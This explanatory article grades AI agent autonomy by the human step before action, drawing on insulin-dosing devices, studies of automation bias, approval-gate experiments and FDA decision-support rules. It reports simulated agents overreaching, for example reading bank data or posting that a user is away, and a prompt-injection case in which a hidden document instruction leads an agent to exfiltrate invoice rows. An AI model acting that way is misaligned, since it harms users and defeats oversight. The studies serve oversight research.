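# Grading AI agent autonomy by the human step between advice and action

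## From advice to automatic action: the basic ideas

An AI agent's autonomy is the degree to which it gets things done without a person. One way to grade it is to ask whether someone must act before the agent's output takes effect, for example by sending the email it drafted or approving the payment it prepared. Medical device regulators have long distinguished software that recommends a treatment from machines that deliver one. The artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with diabetes, moved from recommending to delivering in stages, so it is a good example of what changes when a person no longer has to act.

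### One dose of insulin, four ways

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose, the sugar the body burns for energy, out of the blood and into the tissues. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes little or no insulin, so people have to take it for the rest of their lives. They need a low, steady amount around the clock and a larger dose when they eat (mealtime insulin). The usual aim is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

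Too little insulin is dangerous, but too much is usually dangerous sooner. The brain runs on glucose and stores hardly any. If blood glucose falls too far, a person becomes confused and may then have a seizure, lose consciousness and die within hours of a single dose that was too large. A dose can't be removed once given. In NIDDK's *How Can an Artificial Pancreas Help People with Type 1 Diabetes?*, an interview from the US government's diabetes research institute, a specialist explains that insulin under the skin works slowly and keeps working after the need for it has passed. NIDDK also notes that glucose can drop to dangerous levels while a person sleeps, which makes nights a particular worry.

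Suppose someone has a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and is about to eat pasta containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. How much insulin do they need?

With a meter and nothing else, the person pricks a finger, reads the number and does the arithmetic. Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, one unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. Then:

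dose = 60 ÷ 10 + (200 − 110) ÷ 45 − 1 = 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units

The person injects 7 units. If they misjudge the pasta, or slip in the subtraction, the mistake goes in with the needle.

A dose calculator does the same sum and displays the answer. The person still injects, and can still refuse. The calculator prevents arithmetic errors but not entry errors. If someone types 160 grams instead of 60, it shows 17 units instead of 7. In theory, the ten extra units would lower glucose by 450 mg/dL, in someone who started at 200. Companies are still adding products of this kind. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a report from a diabetes technology conference, lists a dosing feature for background insulin from the sensor maker Dexcom and an app from DreaMed that gives continuous insulin guidance.

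In a hybrid closed loop, a sensor under the skin measures glucose day and night, a pump delivers insulin through a thin tube, and an algorithm links the two. This combination is called automated insulin delivery. The MiniMed 670G, the first such system approved, in 2016, recalculates background insulin every five minutes to bring glucose towards a preset target such as 120 mg/dL, according to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a trial report. The user still has to tell the system about meals, because the sensor detects a meal only once glucose has begun to rise, and insulin acts so slowly that a dose given then is already late.

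In a full closed loop, the person does not have to tell the system about meals. Systems in ordinary use have not reached this stage. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a roadmap from the charity Breakthrough T1D under which a full closed loop must work without mandatory announcements of meals or activity. The system must also meet a performance standard, and even the lowest grade requires glucose to be between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time and below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time.

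*Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, a 2026 statement by the European and American diabetes associations, dates home glucose meters to the 1970s, insulin pumps to the 1990s, continuous glucose sensors to the 2000s and automated insulin delivery to 2016. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (2026) reports that current standards prefer automated delivery for people with type 1 diabetes who can use it safely.

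### Four stages, and a scale with ten levels

All four methods do the same work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Engineers can use the model to choose which stages to automate and how far to automate each one.

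| Method | Sensing | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and a person | Meter, when the person pricks a finger | Person | Person | Person injects |
| Dose calculator | Meter or sensor, plus the person's carbohydrate entry | Calculator | Calculator suggests, person settles | Person injects |
| Hybrid closed loop | Sensor, plus the person's meal announcement | Algorithm | Algorithm, though the person usually starts the mealtime dose | Pump |
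| Full closed loop | Sensor | Algorithm | Algorithm | Pump |

In the hybrid loop, a machine takes the action that the calculator left to the person. The move from the hybrid loop to the full one mostly changes the sensing, because the person no longer types in a number that the sensor cannot measure in time. A good part of removing human control here therefore consists of removing the need for a person's input.

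Grading automation by degrees is older than the four stages. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach, so the practical problem was how to share a job between an operator and a computer of modest ability. Their scale has ten levels, and FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, gives a later wording of it. At the first level, the system offers no help. At the next three, it offers a complete set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out an action if the user approves, and at the sixth, it gives the user a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.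 At the seventh, eighth and ninth, it acts first and then informs the user always, only on request, or only if it judges that necessary. At the tenth, it acts with no human intervention.

Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken these descriptions more seriously than expected. A single scale combines things that the four stages separate. For example, a hybrid closed-loop insulin system sits near the top of the scale for background insulin and somewhere in the middle for the mealtime dose, so no single level describes the device well.

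### The human step

A human step is something a person must do before a system's output takes effect, such as injecting a dose or approving a payment. You can find one by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the owner of a dose calculator falls asleep, no insulin goes in, but a closed loop keeps running the pump while its owner sleeps. On the ten-level scale, the human step therefore disappears between acting on approval and acting unless vetoed. The two can look alike on a screen, with the same message and the same two buttons, but if the person doesn't respond, only the second system acts.

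An advisory function gives information or a recommendation and leaves the act to a person. A closed loop is a system that measures, decides and acts repeatedly without a person in each cycle. In *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025) adopt a narrower definition, from the international standard for medical devices of this kind, for implants that stimulate nerves. Under that definition, the device uses feedback from a sensor to adjust or maintain a bodily variable automatically, by delivering or removing energy or matter. They distinguish a human "in" the loop, who makes every change to the therapy, from a human "on" the loop, who sets the limits and watches over a device that makes the changes. Only the person in the loop performs a human step in the sense used here. The device does not wait for a person on the loop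 before changing the therapy, even if that person is alert, well trained and able to stop it in an emergency.

What is the step good for? It has four possible uses, and a given step may serve all of them or hardly any.

The most obvious use of the human step is checking. Someone who sees 17 units of insulin on the screen for a plate of pasta may well think that looks wrong and start again.

The person also knows about upcoming meals and exercise, which the sensor can't detect in advance. A small trial gives a rough estimate of how much knowing about meals helps. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviews the first human test of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults spent three weeks announcing all their meals, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they felt like it. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 82.3% of the time with full announcement and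 73.8% with none, a gap of about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% throughout, so going without announcements reduced glucose control somewhat but caused no visible increase in dangerous lows. The participants already managed their diabetes tightly, though, and the effect might be larger or smaller in people who start with higher glucose.

A human step also adds delay. Injecting insulin takes a minute or two, and a person using a meter might do it four or five times a day. A loop that adjusts every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day. Most are tiny, and the method works so well because of this speed, but a faulty rule can also act many times before anyone looks.

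Last, the human step establishes who is responsible. Whoever pressed the plunger made the decision, or at least the law and the family can treat them as having made it. Responsibility can still partly be assigned without this step. Marks and colleagues hold that moving to an automated loop lets clinicians intervene less often but does not reduce their responsibility, and the FAA standard treats the user as ultimately responsible for the task. That may be the right rule, but it leaves people answering for individual actions they never saw.

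### The same stages in software

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Definitions vary. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses an existing checklist, under which a system has minimal agency if it pursues a goal, receives information from its environment and can affect that environment. It is fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. An artificial pancreas would meet most of these criteria. The main difference is that its algorithm only decides how much of one drug to give, while an AI agent can choose among many kinds of action and carry them out in sequence.

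An agent that handles a company's bills reads an emailed invoice and looks up the supplier's record (sensing). It compares the amount with the original order and the bank details with those on file (analysing). It then chooses whether to pay, query the invoice or wait (deciding), and submits the transfer (acting). The company can put a human step at different points in this process. The agent might only write a recommendation, which a clerk reads before making the payment by hand. It might fill in the transfer and stop at an approval gate, where an agent must wait until a person permits the next action. Or it might pay and notify the clerk afterwards. If it then moves on to the next invoice, and the next, it is running a closed loop.

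Paying the bill can also involve other actions with their own effects, a complication that insulin dosing mostly lacks. Before paying, the agent may email the supplier with a question or correct an address in the database. Requiring a person to approve the payment does not stop the agent from sending the email. In a system like this, the human step applies to individual actions, so one agent can have it for some actions and not for others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, and scales such as the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sort them into five levels.

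### Paying for the missing person

While a human step is in place, somebody can check the output, add what the machine does not know, slow things down and answer for the result. Those needs remain when the step is removed, so whoever removes it should add other safeguards: hard limits on the size of an action, more testing before release, alarms, a fallback (a safe state or manual mode for when the system can no longer be relied on), records, and a named person in charge. Each further step removed calls for more safeguards. A regulator, or a company governing its own agents, can then turn the grades into tiers, each with its own oversight requirements. Liu and colleagues accept the principle for agents, writing that higher levels of autonomy call for more rigorous controls.

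This way of grading is appealing largely because it is practical. An outsider can check whether a payment leaves the bank without a person approving it, and doesn't need a theory of how the model works internally. The answer also tends to hold when the developer switches to a newer model, unlike most test scores.

The idea is compatible with automation improving results. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* cites a six-month trial in which automated insulin delivery raised time in the target range from 61% to 71% with no increase in severe low glucose. The idea also applies when people check poorly. If they catch few errors, the human step was worth little as a check, and whatever replaces that part of it can be simple.

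The FAA standard takes a stricter view, recommending that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Applied to insulin, that rule would have stopped development at the dose calculator. The grading idea lets the machine act even where a mistake could kill, provided the safeguards are good enough, so it depends on somebody being able to tell whether they are.

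### Device classes and routes to market

Medical device law already uses tiers, but it bases them on overall risk. An adhesive bandage works without anyone continually approving what it does, yet regulators put it in the lowest class because so little can go wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk devices, which must meet general requirements such as proper labelling. Most need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and usually adds special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, when lesser controls would not give enough assurance.

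Three routes to the US market matter here. In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no such equivalent. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category in class I or II, and later products can use the 510(k) route. Premarket approval, the normal route for class III, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, generally with clinical trials. The FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a premarket application, though news reports often confuse these terms. For example, FDA (2026) announced in June that it had cleared the first over-the-counter continuous glucose sensor for children, for people aged two and over who do not use insulin.

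The European Union has four device classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves. For higher classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The assessment becomes more demanding with each class.

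## What a person between advice and action catches, and what they miss

The usual reason for keeping a human step is to have someone check the AI's advice. That person can stop a wrong dose but can also change a right one, so adding them can make the results worse, depending on how often each happens.

### A small model of checking

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Advice is wrong at rate p. The person stops a share c of the wrong advice (the catch rate) and spoils right advice at rate h. If nobody checks, the error rate is p. If somebody does, it is:

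p(1 − c) + (1 − p)h

The first term is wrong advice that gets past the person, and the second is right advice that the person spoils. So the person helps only if pc is greater than (1 − p)h.

Suppose a dose calculator is wrong 1% of the time and its user catches half of the mistakes. In 10,000 doses, 100 are wrong and the user stops 50 of them. If the user also changes 0.1% of the 9,900 correct doses to wrong ones, that adds about 10 errors, and the error rate is about 0.6%. If the user changes 2% of them, that adds 198 errors, and the rate is about 2.5%, which is worse than the 1% with no check. The check breaks even when the user changes about 0.5% of the correct doses, or one in 200, to wrong ones.

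The break-even point falls as the machine improves. If the calculator is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same user must change fewer than one right dose in 2,000 to a wrong one to prevent more errors than they introduce. A check that helps with a poor machine can therefore do net harm with a good one, even if the person is just as careful.

The model also gives all errors equal weight, which is often unreasonable. Refusing a good payment might waste an afternoon, while approving a fraudulent one might cost the whole sum. If missing an error does 20 times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision, the break-even h in the first example rises from 0.5% to about 10%.

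### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The most direct recent test in medicine is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

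Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

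As a rough estimate, that would put the catch rate around 60%. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, notes that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the "catches" may have come from people who never read the bad advice. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. But participants had favourable conditions for catching errors, with recent training and more than 12 minutes per case.

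An older experiment found much lower rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, against 79.7% when it was right. Even the most experienced rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, against 82.3% when it was right.

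What comes with the advice also matters. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When physicians had started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and nobody randomised which answers looked well supported. The result is still worrying, because a careful person would ask to see sources.

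Other physicians did far better with poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 US critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An expert panel had rated every possible treatment in advance. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3%, often by changing a weak plan to a similar but better one, which a count of accepted and rejected advice would miss. Physicians without AI chose the best treatment in 47.1%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The physicians were therefore a real check on the AI, but its advice may not have helped them much.

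There is less evidence from conditions closer to ordinary work, but it is more reassuring. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the wrong answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared doctors' notes with and without a chatbot's help and found no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure how many errors the doctors would have caught.

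### Right advice that people spoil

Studies of automation bias mostly measure c. There is less work on h, but what exists suggests that it can be large.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. In the terms of the model, they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice (c) and about 28% of the right advice (h). If every override turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the error rate rose from 25% to about 36%. To break even while overriding that much right advice, participants would have had to catch 83% of the wrong advice.

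Clinicians can have the same trouble. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 assessments in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of them and were right in 95.9% of those. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 31.7%. Trials of language models have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a model scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two later trials in which physicians did better with the model, but again did not clearly beat the model alone.

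Telling people to be more sceptical probably wouldn't help much, because c and h tend to rise together. Between the first and fourth conditions of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed right advice more often (67.8% to 77.4%) and overrode wrong advice less often (43.8% to 35.4%). The interface changed how often they went along with the AI, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on judging art and found a similar trade-off, in which the participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

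### People who approve an agent's requests

The human check on an AI agent is usually a request for approval before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that people miss dangerous requests, because most requests are presumably harmless. To test what people catch, Anthropic had an outside vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

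Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier, and was arguing for making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose by clicking "approve", and their catch rate might be higher at work. Anthropic doesn't give the rate at which the testers or the classifier refused safe commands, so the experiment measures c but not h. But a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that the ordinary permission request is probably a poor safeguard even with these caveats. With c at 13.6% and p at 1%, a user who refuses more than about one good request in 730 causes more errors than they prevent.

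Experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often in an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, and interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. With experience, users seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but an interruption only helps if it comes before the damage is done.

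Two experiments measured both c and h at approval gates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 overreached, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions through.

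In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and only the file's history shows the problem. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional approval prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and refused 8.3% of the safe ones. With a screen that stated the combined consequence of the agent's steps, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and refused 14.2% of the safe ones.

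The table puts these results into the model. The last two columns are calculations from the published rates, counting every error equally.

| Check | Wrong share (p) | Catch rate (c) | Spoil rate (h) | Errors without and with the person | Person helps if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with AI advice, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 25% | 39% | 28% | 25%, 36% | 42% |
| Approving each action, Yan | 39% | 60% | 6% | 39%, 19% | 9% |
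| Conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% | 8% | 50%, 32% | 16% |
| Consequence screen, Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 76% | 14% | 50%, 19% | 16% |

The approval gates did well here largely because the simulated agents misbehaved so often. A company is unlikely to deploy an agent that oversteps in a third of its actions. If only 1% of requests were bad and people judged them the same way, all of these checks would add more errors than they removed. They could still be worthwhile where missing a bad action does much more harm than refusing a good one. In the two gate experiments, it would have to do roughly 10 to 20 times as much harm for the check to be worthwhile at that 1% rate. The check would clearly be justified for an action that could leak a customer database, but not for renaming a file.

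### Volume, hurry and rare errors

People's habits would change, though. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to the requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

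Time pressure has a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medical and military studies, which attributes automation bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip independent checking when they have a lot else to think about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may reflect fatigue or the need to deliver. Better checking also takes longer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the consequence screen.

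Rare errors are harder to fix. If p is 1%, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time and sees nothing day to day that would make them stop. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so that a dangerous request arrives about every ten working days. A user who catches 5% of these stops one about every 200 working days, which is hardly enough practice to stay good at it. People also need time to notice when advice suddenly gets worse. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's help dropped partway through, and found that performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered.

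The person's skill may also decline. TIME describes a study of doctors who used an AI tool for colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found fewer precancerous growths than they had before they started using it. The researchers were unsure why. If the effect is real, a person could catch a smaller share of an AI's errors while the AI is building a good record.

### Price's case against relying on the clinician

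Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that medical AI policy relies too heavily on the clinician in the loop. His *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) describes three levels of oversight. Regulators and national bodies review products centrally, hospitals test them locally, and individual clinicians are supposed to make sure the system works for each patient. A large part of the burden falls on the clinician. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

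Price first objects that clinicians aren't very good at this. In an interview with Michigan Law, he says they lack time, defer to machines that are usually right, and in many cases trained before anyone taught these skills. Some faults would also be hard for any individual to see from a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) retells his example of a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building's equipment and surroundings instead of signs of disease.

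His second objection is that the clinician is often absent, and AI could be most valuable in places without specialists. If a tool for detecting eye disease needs an ophthalmologist to confirm each result, it is of little use to a clinic that has no ophthalmologist. This objection would hold even if specialists caught every error.

Price (2024), in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, points out that people may want a physician in the loop for different reasons. Designers may want the physician to improve accuracy, patients may want someone who puts their interests first or treats them with dignity, and physicians may want to stay in charge. A physician can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Price adds that the FDA's reliance on independent review assumes an expert with time to spare, and that a system built around such an expert may fail when the expert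 is missing.

Price wants regulators to give clinicians clear, limited tasks, test products with minimal clinician oversight, and monitor how person and machine perform together. In a Lancet viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call much of this oversight symbolic.

The experiments support Price's first objection, but unevenly. The radiologists and the coding testers were poor checks, while the sepsis specialists did considerably better than the bad advice they were given. Clinicians can therefore add something, and policy needs measurements for the particular task. Removing the person also creates a new dependence, because an AI that works alone and passes difficult cases to a doctor has to recognise which cases are difficult. *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) gives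 this warning, and compares the doctor to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office.

### Ways to improve the check

One reply to Price is to keep the person but ask them for fewer, better-placed decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of every step, and others that screen actions by risk and ask only about the doubtful ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, so people seem to engage more with plans. However, they may reject a plan just because they dislike it, and the figures don't show how many dangerous plans they catch.

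Yan tested a version of this idea, with poor results. Some participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. So reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. Automated screening has better results, such as the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but there a second machine catches most of the overreach.

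Another suggestion is to show the evidence before the recommendation, so that people form their own view first. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this with other methods that make users consider the evidence for themselves, such as "cognitive forcing", where the interface makes a person think before they can accept an answer. Experiments on related ideas have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis over conventional resources. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions, against 56.3% with a plain recommendation. The researchers had expected the less directive advice to leave physicians more room to think. Hossain and colleagues found that most of the improvement at their approval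 gate came from giving people more information. Their reorganised screen did somewhat better than a chronological log with the same facts, but the difference could have been chance. None of these experiments isolates the effect of evidence-first order on the catch rate.

Experts can thoroughly examine a random sample of outputs instead of checking every one, as Price proposes for products already on the market. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a European product that reports normal chest X-rays by itself while people regularly audit a sample. Hardian is a consultancy and the product's maker is its client, and an example of use is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. At 0.1%, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling can reveal that a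 system has deteriorated, but it can't undo a payment or an injection, so it suits actions that are reversible or individually minor.

The last proposal is to plant harmless test errors with known answers in the normal flow of work and count how many of them people stop. Anthropic's experiment did this with one command per session, and Liu proposes a more general protocol that records a person's judgement before and after wrong advice. The method can measure c, but it needs a fair number of errors. When c is near 50%, 20 planted errors leave an uncertainty of about 22 percentage points either way, and 200 leave about 7. The test should also include good recommendations, or a reviewer who refuses everything will get a perfect score. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Liu's reanalysis addresses whether regular test errors would also keep reviewers alert. The closest result is from *Warning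 people about the risk of AI error*, which found that a warning made people less likely to pick up a biased AI's mistakes when classifying tissue samples.

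## How US law treats software that only advises

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a program that advises professionals depends partly on whether they can check its advice. The rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and excluded some advisory software from the legal definition of a medical device. Before that, it was unclear how much of this software the FDA could regulate. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law review article, describes the change as an attempt to clear this up by expressly removing part of the FDA's jurisdiction.

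### The four criteria

The wording is in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. In plain words, a software function is not a device if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
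3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One of its examples is a tool that takes laboratory glucose results and a prediabetes diagnosis from a patient's record and gives the doctor a list of possible next steps, such as more frequent visits or referral to a specialist.

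The tool meets criterion 1 because a single laboratory result is not a "pattern". Readings from a continuous glucose sensor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device even if it only advises a specialist. Criterion 1 therefore depends on the kind of data, regardless of the human step. An artificial pancreas could never qualify, however well its maker explained the algorithm, because it analyses such readings.

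The tool easily meets criterion 2, since doctors use glucose results and diagnoses in ordinary care. It meets criterion 3 because it gives a doctor options to choose from. It would generally fail criterion 3 if it gave an action-directing output, meaning information that pushes the reader towards one particular act, such as an instruction to prescribe a certain drug.

Criterion 4 depends on what the maker tells the doctor. The FDA recommends that the maker name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in testing. It also recommends that the tool show patient facts relevant to the recommendation and flag any expected result missing from the record.

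### Why a human step is not enough

In every case these criteria cover, a professional stands between the advice and the patient. If a human step were enough, criterion 3 would largely suffice and criterion 4 would be unnecessary.

Two of the FDA's examples describe almost the same product. One ranks cancer drugs for a doctor, using a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The other does the same for depression treatments. In both, the decision isn't urgent and the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies. The cancer tool is not a device because it identifies the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device.

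Another example is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published summary results. It is still a device, because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

Criterion 4 is meant to ensure that the human step can work as a check, but it does not require anyone to show that it does. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum rate at which users must catch errors. The criterion also depends on what the maker intends, so a tool doesn't obviously become a device just because busy doctors accept its suggestions without reading them.

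### What the FDA loosened in 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It replaced *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), which many software makers had considered too strict.

The biggest change concerns software that gives one recommendation. In 2022, the FDA said that software failed criterion 3 if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, but could pass if it gave a list of options. It argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. It also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so software that produced one was a device.

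The FDA still holds that a specific output fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device requirements. Its examples include several risk scores. The law firm Cooley says in its summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), that single-recommendation software can now count as non-device software. The better reading seems to be that of Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), who say in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the software is still a device, and that the FDA has chosen not to regulate it but could change its mind.

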